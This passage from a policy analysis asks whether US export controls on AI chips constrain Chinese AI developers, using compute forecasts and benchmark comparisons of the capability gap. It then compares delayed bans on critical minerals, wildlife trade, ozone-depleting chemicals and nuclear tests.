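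The two sides also disagree about which effect of efficiency matters more. If a method lets a company train a given model with a tenth of the chips, a company with few chips can build that model. Heim and Huang call this the access effect. A company with many chips can use the same method to build something better, which they call the performance effect. Brookings put more weight on the access effect, while Heim and Huang put more on the performance effect.

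A harder problem for supporters of the controls is that if 2,048 chips are enough to train a model like V3, a smuggler could supply them, and a determined buyer could train one without waiting for any lag to end. Heim and Huang more or less accept this. They expected controls to have little effect on individual training runs and more effect on a whole industry, because companies typically use 60% to 80% of their compute to serve users. They also predicted that if the next generation of models needed 100,000 chips to train, the controls would hold back China's best developers significantly.

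### How far behind Chinese models are

By late 2026, Chinese models should have been catching up if the controls had failed, or starting to fall further behind if the controls had only needed time. The evidence so far doesn't clearly show either.

From 2023 until about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluation center, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.

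CAISI uses a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, choosing the scores that best explain which models solved which tasks. A lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

The estimated gap depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, its own data put V4 about level with American models only two months old. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on a well-known mathematics test, scoring 97% against 100%, but it scored 44% against 78% on a programming test that CAISI had never published. CAISI works for one side in the race, but it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results. Private tests are also harder for a developer to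 train for, so CAISI's estimate of eight months is probably the better one.

Other measures from 2026 disagree even more:

- Stanford University's AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model just 2.7% ahead in March, Business Today (2026) reported.
- In July, analysts thought that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, could narrow the gap to weeks, according to Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*.
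- Three days later came UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a British and American government test of hacking skills. K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported.
- In October its successor, K3.1 Pro, was fourth on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points behind the leader, according to Park Jong-jin (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격*, an article in the South Korean newspaper ETNews. DeepSeek came second in the same firm's cybersecurity evaluation.

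Estimates of a lag in months can differ even when they use the same index. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by four months, or eight points on its index. (The open-weight models include DeepSeek's and Moonshot's, but this is not a comparison of countries.) Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate eight points is about seven months. A recent speedup at the frontier may explain some of the difference, but the method of counting matters too. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that models arrive in jumps, so a follower's best model usually falls between two of the leader's. Counting from the older one overstates the gap, and counting from the newer one understates it. scaling01 recommends comparing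 smooth trend lines, as CAISI does.

A forecaster should therefore use one measure throughout. Comparing Epoch AI's seven months for 2025 with the "weeks" of July 2026 would suggest that the gap is collapsing, while comparing it with CAISI's eight months would suggest hardly any change.

### What the late 2026 evidence supports

The evidence on chips fits Heim and Huang's view better than the evidence on models does. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that by September 2026 Huawei had postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand in China. Somala and Bye (2026) estimated in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei would produce about a twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Yet the capability gap, at seven or eight months, is about what it was before Chinese companies ran short of chips.

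Brookings can cite CAISI's finding that V4 was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks. But CAISI compared what users pay, and a company can cut prices for reasons other than efficiency. Even if V4 is more efficient, chip scarcity may not be the cause, since developers with plenty of chips have also been finding efficient methods.

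DeepSeek has also begun to rely on Chinese hardware. In December 2026 it said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). It reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's newer 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia (Hart, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, 2026).

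Running a finished model on Huawei chips is much easier than training one on them, and the V4.1 announcement concerns only running. But running models on Huawei chips frees older Nvidia chips for training. Suppose a company has 50,000 Nvidia chips and uses 70% of them to serve users. If Huawei chips take over all of that work, the number of Nvidia chips available for training rises from 15,000 to 50,000. Domestic chips can therefore make an old stock of foreign ones last longer, which lengthens the effect lag.

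Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are starting to power training runs. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. But Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

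In late November, commentators began to predict a wider gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put it at up to nine months, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described the American lead as growing from between three and six months to nine months. On CAISI's measure, the gap was already eight months in April, so nine months would be a small increase.

A wider gap would also be hard to attribute to chip controls alone. Parekh explains that Chinese companies had relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, rented Nvidia chips, and distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. American officials and AI companies acted against all three in the same month. Distillation may explain much of why the gap stayed small while the difference in chips grew. It transfers capability without hardware, so chip counts don't include it.

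### Adding up a rival's compute

A forecast of a rival's compute needs five sources of supply and a multiplier:

effective compute = (old stock + lawful imports + domestic output + rented foreign compute + illicit supply) × efficiency

Old stock is the chips from before the forecast starts that still work, including any stockpile. Efficiency is how much more capability developers get from the same chips than they did at the start. Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents. As ChinaTalk explains, they divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. This ignores memory and software, so it overrates some chips and underrates others.

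The old stock is hard to measure even with satellites. Epoch AI used satellite images to identify the rooftop cooling units at Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China, then estimated how much power the buildings could use and how many chips that would support. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger had about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. The 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000, almost a factor of four. Published estimates of China's total data center capacity, of all kinds, differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

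Horinger also shows how slowly purchases become working compute. Cottier and Bye assume four months between a chip's sale and its first use. Most of the site's chips are 910Cs, and many of those probably contain memory that Chinese companies bought before the December 2024 ban. One building began operating by August 2026, so stockpiled memory may still have been adding capacity 20 months after the ban.

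The worked example below starts in early 2027 with ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents (1.8 to 4.8 million). Suppose 600,000 of these are rented. That leaves 2.2 million in China, with a range of 1.2 to 4.2 million. Suppose also that the November 2026 rule halves the rented part to 300,000, with a range from 100,000 if it works very well to 600,000 if it fails. The other assumptions, in H100-equivalents a year, are:

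- lawful imports of 100,000 (0 to 300,000)
- domestic output of 600,000 (250,000 to 1.2 million), where the low figure is close to what Huawei might make with Chinese memory alone
- illicit supply of 100,000 (0 to 300,000)

The owners lose 2% of their chips each month, as in the earlier stock equation. The table gives millions of H100-equivalents, with the low and high cases in parentheses.

| | Early 2027 | Early 2028 | Early 2029 | Early 2031 |
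|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old stock | 2.2 (1.2–4.2) | 1.7 (0.9–3.3) | 1.4 (0.7–2.6) | 0.8 (0.5–1.6) |
| New chips from all three sources | 0 | 0.7 (0.2–1.6) | 1.3 (0.4–2.9) | 2.1 (0.6–4.6) |
| Rented abroad | 0.3 (0.1–0.6) | 0.3 (0.1–0.6) | 0.3 (0.1–0.6) | 0.3 (0.1–0.6) |
| Total | 2.5 (1.3–4.8) | 2.7 (1.3–5.5) | 2.9 (1.2–6.1) | 3.2 (1.2–6.8) |
| Old stock's share of the range | 86% | 56% | 39% | 20% |

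At first, most of the uncertainty comes from the old stock, and this part shrinks as the chips wear out. The total range still widens, because errors in estimating new supply accumulate. If better intelligence narrowed the estimate of the old stock to between 2.0 and 2.4 million chips, the width of the range for early 2028 would fall from 4.2 to 2.2 million, but the width for early 2031 would fall only from 5.6 to 4.6 million. For forecasts of the 2030s, studying Chinese memory factories is therefore more useful than studying how many chips Nvidia sold in 2023.

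The ranges are somewhat too wide, because the low figures are unlikely to all be right at once, as are the high ones. The example also simplifies by holding yearly supply constant. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from almost threefold to ninefold. A change in American policy could matter more than any of this. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that if the United States let China buy three million H200s in 2026, the chips would provide more compute than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. In the example, they would more than double China's total.

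### From compute to capability

Efficiency adds more uncertainty than all the chip terms together. If it improves threefold a year, with a range of twofold to sixfold, the multiplier after two years is 9, with a range of 4 to 36. In the table, the high case for early 2029 is about five times the low case. Multiplying the high case by 36 and the low case by 4 raises that ratio to 44.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models from 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates had usually been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has clarified that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage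 after a model has learned to predict text. A commenter on that post pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% of that speed, 25,000 of them would take about four months to perform 10^26 operations. Horinger's chips could do it in about ten weeks even at 20%. By this measure, at least one Chinese site already has enough hardware to train a model the size of most 2026 Claude models. That weakens the assumption behind Heim and Huang's prediction, that leading models would need 100,000 chips. It also weakens Brookings' argument, because a company made rapid gains in efficiency while it had plenty of chips.

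Chip counts still matter, though. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A developer with the same labor as its rival but a fourteenth of the research compute, roughly the ratio of Horinger to Colossus 2, would progress about 30% as fast. If it had to discover everything itself, it would fall behind by more than eight months every year. Chinese developers have not fallen behind nearly that fast, so either they must be learning much of what they need from published papers, hired researchers and American models' outputs, or their disadvantage in research compute must be smaller.

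Efficiency also depends on how much compute a developer has. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes methods that help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his invented example, one method gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 operations and a fourfold gain at 10^25. Two developers who know the same method can therefore benefit from it differently, so a forecast that assumes equal efficiency will underestimate the advantage of the one with more chips.

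A ratio of compute can be turned into months with

gap in months = 12 × ln(R) ÷ ln(G)

where R is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and G is how many times the leader's effective compute grows each year. Suppose the leader's chips grow 2.3-fold a year, as Nvidia's installed total did from 2019 to 2024, and efficiency improves two- to sixfold. A developer with only Horinger would then trail one with Colossus 2 by between 12 and 21 months. CAISI's measured gap is eight months, and the formula's figure is too high for the same reasons as the 30% above. A forecaster who relies on chip counts alone will probably overestimate the gap, and should correct for how easily the follower can copy.

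### Two common errors

Many commentators assessed the October 2023 control too soon. A fair test has to wait until the old stock can no longer support leading models. Epoch AI estimates that chips are used in the largest training runs for a median of 3.9 years after release. On that basis, the H800, which Nvidia designed after the October 2022 rules, should drop out of those runs in late 2026 or early 2027. Putting its replacements into service then takes about four months, and training and releasing a model on them takes several more. The earliest date for a fair test is therefore the second half of 2027, more than two and a half years after DeepSeek-V3 was released.

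The other common error is to treat a surge as lasting growth. Huawei's estimated shipments of Ascend chips rose 59% in 2025, to 805,000, but Huawei was using up stockpiled memory that Patel and colleagues expected Chinese factories to replace only in part. Extending the 2025 growth rate to forecast about 1.3 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027 ignores this expected memory shortfall.

Extrapolating the growth of a single site can lead to the same error. Horinger grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. At that growth rate it would pass 500,000 by February 2028, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects only 141,000, because Huawei had just one new building under construction. The remedy in both cases is to forecast what limits growth, such as memory or finished buildings, rather than the total.

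### Can the lag argument be tested?

A supporter of export controls can use the effect lag to explain almost any result, by saying that good Chinese models come from developers still using old chips and that poor ones show the controls have started to work. After DeepSeek's success, the Foundation for American Innovation wrote that "export controls require patience", but it didn't say how long to wait. The United States has also issued a major new chip control almost every year, and each one can start a new lag.

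The objection holds against anyone who estimates the lag only after seeing the result. But people can estimate it beforehand from things such as how many chips a country has and how fast they become obsolete. For example, a January 2025 forecast that DeepSeek's H800s would support leading models until about the end of 2026 could be proved wrong. Each control needs its own forecast date for when the lag ends, so that forecasters cannot use H20s bought in 2025 to excuse a wrong forecast about H800s.

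The argument that controls backfire is also hard to disprove. Its proponents can attribute any improvement in Chinese models to inventiveness forced by scarcity, and can explain a lack of improvement by saying the benefits are still to come. Brookings called it inevitable that China would make its own leading-edge chips but did not say when. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was more specific. According to CSIS, he told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading an effort to make China more than 70% self-sufficient across the whole chip supply chain by 2028.

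The table proposes four tests. The thresholds are judgments, and a result between them would not settle much.

| What to observe | By when | Supports the lag argument | Supports the view that controls fail or backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap on private benchmarks, measured as CAISI does now | End of 2027 | 12 months or more | 4 months or less |
| Largest Chinese AI site compared with the largest American one | Early 2028 | Under 10% | Over 25% |
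| Huawei's AI chip sales abroad | End of 2027 | Still restricted by demand in China | Large, with prices falling in China |
| Best model trained only on Chinese chips with Chinese memory | End of 2028 | More than 12 months behind, or none | Within 6 months of the frontier |

The capability gap is the most important test and the easiest to misread. By the end of 2027, the H800s should be too old for leading training runs, Huawei should have used up its foreign memory, and the grace period for rented chips will have been over for ten months. A wider gap could then come from a shortage of chips, but it could also come from the crackdown on distillation. If the gap widens while Chinese companies have plenty of chips, the crackdown is the more likely cause. The middle two tests help check this because they measure the supply of chips, not the quality of models.

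The last test comes closest to what Brookings predicted. A leading model trained on Chinese hardware would mean that the controls no longer did much to constrain China's best developers, regardless of how many stockpiled chips remained. Cheap or cleverly designed Chinese models would not be enough to pass the test, because efficient methods can also come from abroad or from a company with many chips.

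A large change in American policy would spoil the first two tests. If Washington let China buy millions of H200s in 2027, Chinese models might catch up and both sides would claim to have been right. Forecasters should therefore attach a condition to each prediction, such as lawful imports staying below 300,000 H100-equivalents a year, and withdraw the prediction if the condition fails. They should also publish the size of the stockpile they assume, because otherwise they can blame a failed forecast on chips that nobody had counted.

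## Delayed bans in other fields: minerals, wildlife, ozone and nuclear tests

Most chip controls are too recent to know their full effect. Governments have announced bans in advance in other fields for decades, and some of those bans are old enough to assess. China's mineral controls are as new as the chip controls, but they are useful because monthly export figures are available from before and after the deadline.

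### Gallium and germanium in 2023

On July 3, 2023, China's commerce ministry announced that exporters would need a license to sell gallium and germanium abroad starting August 1. Both metals go into chips and solar cells. China produced close to 90% of the world's gallium and about 60% of its germanium in 2022, according to *Germanium and Gallium* (Blackwood and DeFilippo, 2024), a briefing from the US International Trade Commission.

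Foreign buyers stocked up in the 29 days before China's export controls took effect. Germanium exports more than doubled from June to July, to 8.63 metric tons, and then fell to zero in August, according to Mining Weekly's *China exported no germanium, gallium in Aug after export curbs*. Exports of gallium products reached 7.58 tons in July, almost five times the June figure, according to The Manila Times (2023). Other figures for July gallium exports are lower, at 5.15 tons in Mining Weekly and 6.9 tons in Blackwood and DeFilippo, perhaps because each source covers different products.

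Whether July's purchases amounted to a stockpile depends on what counts as a normal month. The Manila Times' figures imply that June exports were only 1.6 tons, so buyers received about 6 tons extra in July. South China Morning Post's *China’s gallium export volume for December hit highest level since July* put exports at almost nothing in August and September, 0.25 tons in October and 1.53 in November. At June's rate, buyers would have received 6.4 tons over those four months instead of 1.8, so the July surplus more than covered the shortage. But the monthly average in 2022 was 7.9 tons. By that standard, July produced no surplus, and buyers were 30 tons short over the next four months. July's exports were the highest of any month in 2023 up to then, so demand had probably weakened since 2022, and a normal month was somewhere between 1.6 and 7.9 tons.

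The drop to zero doesn't prove that buyers had large stocks either, because exporters could not ship without a license, and news of the first approvals came only on September 21. Prices suggest that many buyers had too little. The price of gallium reportedly rose 27% in the week of the announcement. By October the world price was 68% higher than in July, although the price inside China had risen only 18%.

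American companies stored very little gallium. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a summary from the US Geological Survey, puts users' stocks at 2,780 kilograms at the end of 2022 and 3,340 a year later. At the rate they were using gallium, the increase was enough for about 11 days and the whole stock for about ten weeks. Cost can hardly explain this. At 2025 import prices, a year's supply for the country would have cost $11 million, less than a thousandth of the value of the H20 chips Chinese companies had on order that spring.

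In December 2024 China banned all gallium exports to the United States. American users still consumed slightly more in 2025 than in 2024, and their stocks barely changed, because they had other suppliers. Wübbeke (2025) found in *China's gallium exports* that direct Chinese shipments to the United States had stopped with the 2023 controls, while those to Germany, Japan and South Korea resumed within two to three months. Those countries could use the metal or resell it, and Japan and Germany were among the main sources of American imports. China makes 99% of the world's newly produced gallium, so some of what American companies bought elsewhere had probably come from China.

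American imports more than doubled in 2025, to an estimated 25 tons, while users consumed 19 tons and added nothing to their own stocks. Traders or others may be holding the remaining 6 tons or so, or companies may have exported it, but Schnebele gives no export figure. Official statistics can miss a stock equal to several months of use, even for a metal that one country produces almost alone.

China suspended its ban on sales to the United States for a year in November 2025, and on November 24, 2026 extended the suspension until January 27, 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The ban on sales to American military users remains in force. American companies therefore know when the wider ban could return and have a strong reason to buy before then.

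### How Beijing kept buyers from stockpiling rare earths

China gave no such notice in April 2025, when it began requiring licenses for seven rare earth elements and for the permanent magnets that contain them. Carmakers soon ran short. Trivium China's *Beijing warns against foreign stockpiling of REEs* (2025) explains that many companies had little in reserve because supply had long been stable and they wanted to save on storage.

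Once exports partly resumed, foreign companies wanted bigger reserves. The Financial Times' *China cracks down on foreign companies stockpiling rare earths* (August 2025) reported that officials had warned them that anyone who built large inventories would face shortages. An unnamed person familiar with the matter said the authorities were deliberately limiting the volumes they approved to keep supply as "a leverage point". The US-China Business Council (USCBC), which represents American companies, similarly reported that its members found officials looked harder at large orders, especially those above the applicant's historical average.

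Beijing later wrote this approach into longer-term permits. In December, the commerce ministry confirmed that it had approved the first "general licenses", which cover repeated shipments (MOFCOM, 2025). A typical one lasts a year, reflects the company's past shipment volumes and has a fixed cap for each quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *China’s Rare Earth Controls Leave US Firms Scrambling for Alternatives*. Under such a cap, a company can stockpile only by using less than it receives, and it would have to cut its consumption by a fifth to build a three-month reserve within a year.

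A cap on each company would be easy to evade if buyers could order through intermediaries, as Huawei did to get logic dies from TSMC. USCBC's *Latest Developments in China’s Export Licensing Regime for Critical Minerals* reports closer scrutiny of distributors, trading companies and new customers whose resale arrangements are unclear.

Export figures confirm that Beijing held deliveries down. Magnet exports in the three months to June 2025 were about half their level of a year earlier. Exports to the United States fell to 46 tons in May and recovered to 619 in July after a trade truce, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s Magnet Exports to US Hit Six-Month High After Truce* (2025). The motive can't be inferred from these figures, because Beijing would have cut exports whether it wanted to punish American factories or prevent stockpiling. The scrutiny of unusually large orders is better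 evidence that it wanted to prevent stockpiling, because it singles out companies trying to build reserves.

These limits also have a downside for China. The Deep Dive reports that about three-quarters of the affected companies are looking for suppliers elsewhere, and that more than a third have taken concrete steps. But some have moved production to China, including the American motor maker Regal Rexnord, which shifted some of its work there so that it could export finished products instead of magnets.

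On October 9, 2025, China announced much broader controls. They added five more elements and a counterpart to the American foreign direct product rule, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese customs data reveal deeper US dependence on Chinese rare earths*. Under MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), even foreign exporters would need Beijing's approval for some goods with traces of Chinese rare earths, including devices for chipmaking and AI. The measures had staggered effective dates, according to Thomson Reuters' *China expands export controls on rare earths, battery materials, and related technologies*. Most had not yet taken effect when Beijing paused them for a year in November, after Presidents Xi and Trump met.

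On November 9, 2026, with the pause about to end, the ministry extended it to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). If the controls take effect then, buyers will have had 458 days of notice. That notice is less useful for the original seven elements because the licensing system of April 2025 remains in force, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce has pointed out. The White House had said that China would "effectively eliminate" its mineral controls, according to *US business group says some critical minerals are ‘nearly unobtainable’ from China*. Yttrium and samarium are among the elements still in severely short supply. The five elements added in October are easier to stockpile because the pause also suspended their license requirement.

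Beijing's method of capping purchases based on past orders would be practical for AI chips because Nvidia and its distributors know what each customer has bought before. But such a cap is much harsher on a fast-growing AI company than on a carmaker with steady output. It also gives less leverage over buyers of durable goods, because an AI company under the cap keeps adding chips to those it already has.

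### Trade in endangered species

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) restricts trade in species according to the appendix that lists them. Species in Appendix II can cross borders with a permit, while Appendix I bans almost all commercial trade. A proposal to move a species from Appendix II to Appendix I is public long before governments vote on it, so traders can anticipate the ban.

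In *Can bans stimulate wildlife trade?* (Rivalan, Delmas and colleagues, 2007), a commentary in *Nature*, ecologists measured how traders used the delay before a ban. A ban generally takes effect 240 to 420 days after it is proposed, and legal imports tended to spike during that period, according to *Wildlife trade bans can increase trading* (2007). Later papers usually cite the *Nature* commentary for an average rise of 135% among 46 species. If traders normally buy 100 animals of a species a year, a rise of that size in the year before the ban would bring the total to 235, and the extra 135 would meet normal demand for about 16 months.

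The coming ban may not explain all of the rise. Conservationists tend to propose bans for species whose trade is already growing, and some of that growth would have continued anyway. The House committee's data on Chinese chipmakers have the same weakness. Still, a spike that starts right after the proposal and ends when the ban begins is better evidence of stockpiling than a steady trend would be. Rivalan and colleagues acknowledged that more field work was needed to learn how such spikes affect wild populations.

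Susan Mainka of the World Conservation Union objected that repeated proposals about elephants since 1989 had not caused similar jumps in illicit trade, according to ENN's *Ban on Selling Wildlife May Fuel Trade*. Her point limits how far the main finding generalizes but doesn't contradict it, because the finding concerned legal trade before a ban. Elephants were also unusual because they were already so well known that another proposal gave traders little new information.

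Later research has not settled the question. Morton and Edwards found that, for most species, the volume of CITES-managed trade changed little when the species' status changed on the Red List, a scientific ranking of extinction risk. But a Red List entry doesn't ban trade, so traders had no deadline to beat. *Banning Wildlife Trade Can Boost the Unregulated Trade of Threatened Species* (Kubo, Mieno and colleagues, 2025) uses 11 years of online sales to study Japanese bans on three species, and notes that few studies of wildlife bans use methods that can establish causes. The problem described in its title also arose under chip controls, when Chinese factories bought more of ASML's older scanners once they could no longer get the newer ones.

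Expectations of scarcity can also keep a market going after a ban. Both African rhino species were in Appendix I by 1977. According to *An analysis of threats, strategies, and opportunities for African rhinoceros conservation*, the listings caused a sharp rise in the black market price of horn, which led to more poaching and speculation. Demand was growing at about the same time in Yemen, where craftsmen carved horn into dagger handles, so the ban probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

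For chips, the most useful finding here is that a formal proposal, like the MATCH Act, works as a warning even if it may fail. Wildlife supply differs from chip supply because animals taken this year cannot breed next year, so a rush before a ban may do permanent harm even if the ban then works perfectly.

Rivalan and colleagues suggested that CITES act faster and closely monitor permits and quotas during the transition. China's rare earth licensing matches the second suggestion almost exactly, though its purpose is very different.

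### The ozone treaty's baselines

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It first targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. From July 1989, it limited industrial countries to their 1986 levels. Because 1986 was already over, no country could raise its limit by making more CFCs before the freeze. According to industry figures, output of the two main CFCs was higher in 1987 and 1988 than in 1986, but it had been growing since the early 1980s.

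The treaty made one exception to the 1986 baseline, mainly for the Soviet Union and its five-year plan. A country could add to its baseline the output of a plant that was under construction or contract before the treaty was signed. The country's laws had to provide for the plant before 1987, the plant had to be finished by the end of 1990, and the country's consumption could not exceed 0.5 kilograms per person. Like the savings clause in the Huawei rule, the exception protected investments already under way without rewarding a last-minute rush.

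Stored chemicals got gentler treatment. The protocol defines a country's consumption as

consumption = production + imports − exports

so gas counts when a factory makes it or an importer brings it in. Drawing it from a warehouse later counts for nothing. Industrial countries stopped producing halons, used to put out fires, at the start of 1994, yet airlines went on relying on old and recycled halon for decades. Users of the pesticide methyl bromide could get exemptions after the phase-out only if stocks could not meet their needs. That required officials to know how large the stocks were, and American companies fought to keep the total confidential.

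The United States discouraged hoarding in another way, by taxing CFCs. The tax began in 1990 at $1.37 a pound and reached $5.35 by 1995. Whenever the rate rose, the government charged the difference on CFCs already in storage, so dealers could not avoid the increase by buying early. In terms of the earlier inventory model, the tax raised the cost of holding each unit.

Developing countries with low consumption received a ten-year grace period. Negotiators often chose future years as the baselines for these countries' limits and for limits on later chemicals. HCFCs were the first replacement for CFCs and do less damage to the ozone layer. HFCs, the next replacement, do not damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases.

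| Limit | Agreed | Baseline | Freeze begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, industrial countries | 1987 | 1986 | 1989 |
| CFCs, developing countries | 1987 | Average of 1995–97, or 0.3 kg per person if lower | 1999 |
| HCFCs, developing countries | 2007 | Average of 2009–10 | 2013 |
| HFCs, China and most developing countries | 2016 | Average of 2020–22, plus 65% of the HCFC baseline | 2024 |
| HFCs, India and nine others | 2016 | Average of 2024–26, plus 65% of the HCFC baseline | 2028 |

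When a treaty bases a country's limit on its production in future years, the country has a strong reason to produce more in those years. Suppose China made an extra 100 units of HFCs in each of the three baseline years. Its annual limit would be 100 units higher from 2024 to 2028, 90 higher until 2034, 70 until 2039 and 50 until 2044, as the treaty's cuts take effect. Making the extra 300 units would allow China to make more than 1,600 additional units through 2044.

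The negotiators weakened this incentive in several ways. Averaging over three years means that a 30% jump in one year raises the average by only 10%. The HCFC term dilutes any increase because it is already fixed. If HFCs contribute 100 units to the baseline and HCFCs 50, raising HFC output by 20% raises the limit by 13%. For CFCs, the cap of 0.3 kilograms per person similarly limited the gain from any increase. In 2007 governments also shortened the time countries had to raise their baselines. Under the old rules, developing countries' HCFCs would have had a 2015 baseline, but the new baseline period began 15 months after the decision.

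It is harder to tell whether countries exploited these baselines. Developing countries' use of HCFCs grew up to 2009–10, but it had already been growing for years as more people bought air conditioners. The HFC case looks more like deliberate early production. Chinese trade press described a price war from 2020 to 2022, as manufacturers competed for larger shares of the quotas that Beijing would later base on those years. Prices rose steeply once the quotas began in 2024. However, the pandemic had cut demand and the industry already had more factories than it needed, so prices would probably have been low anyway. The price war is good evidence that companies cared about their share of the baseline, but weaker evidence that their competition raised China's total output.

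Stockpiled CFCs matter less than stockpiled chips because they leak out or get used up, while chips keep working for years. Exempting existing CFC stocks from a ban therefore mainly delays when users must switch to alternatives.

### Nuclear tests before a limit

On July 3, 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The ban did not apply until March 31, 1976, which left 637 days for larger tests.

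The United States held around 20 tests a year throughout those years, but the tests grew larger. According to official records, about half a dozen tests in the first three months of 1976 exceeded 200 kilotons, including two on March 17. Explosions that large had been rare in 1973 and 1974. The Soviet Union also set off very large explosions at Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic site, in late 1974 and in 1975. The weapons laboratories may have planned many of these tests before 1974, because warheads in development needed them. But the deadline seems to have determined when they took place, since few programs would otherwise hold so many of their largest tests in one quarter.

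The clearest example of a rush is an earlier one, from nuclear testing. On August 22, 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend tests from October 31. The number of tests then jumped. American crews in Nevada carried out 37 between September 12 and October 30, some of them small safety experiments.

France and China both tested nuclear weapons shortly before the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature on September 24, 1996. In June 1995, President Chirac announced that France would end a three-year pause with a final series of up to eight tests. It carried out six between September 1995 and late January 1996, about as many as in a full year before the pause. France wanted to check a new submarine warhead and gather data for the computer simulations that would replace testing. The series was therefore partly a rush to test before the ban and partly an investment in a substitute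 for testing. SMIC's work on its own process while TSMC still supplied Huawei was a similar investment.

China's record looks more like ordinary testing. China carried out two tests a year from 1994 to 1996, the last on July 29, 1996. The two 1996 tests came within eight weeks of each other, which suggests some concern for the deadline, but the yearly pace did not rise. Chinese planners had known since at least 1994 that governments were negotiating a ban, so they may have planned their whole program around the ban, and a rush spread over several years can look like a normal schedule.

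A country cannot stockpile nuclear tests, but it can keep what it learns from them, just as a developer that rents chips can keep the models it trains. The 1976 deadline changed the size of American tests but not the yearly count, so analysts trying to detect a rush to train models would have to look at the size of training runs as well as their number. This would be harder than detecting nuclear tests, because seismometers on other continents can record a large underground explosion, while a training run may look from outside like any other work in a data center.

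### Comparing the four fields

The table compares the main cases. For minerals, it combines the 2023 notice with the licensing system China used for rare earths from 2025.

| Field | Notice | Ease of storage | Visibility of stocks | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals | 29 days for gallium and germanium | Easy and cheap | Poor, especially for traders' stocks | Past shipments, for rare earth licenses |
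| Wildlife | 240–420 days from proposal to ban | Easy for horn and skins, hard for live animals | Permits record legal trade but not private stocks | None for the ban itself |
| Ozone | About 21 months for the first CFC freeze | Easy, but each use depletes the stock | Good for production, poor for stored gas | Past year for rich countries' CFCs, often future years elsewhere |
| Nuclear tests | 637 days for the 1976 limit | Impossible for tests, easy for their results | Others can detect large explosions but not what the testers learned | None, since the limit was a fixed size |

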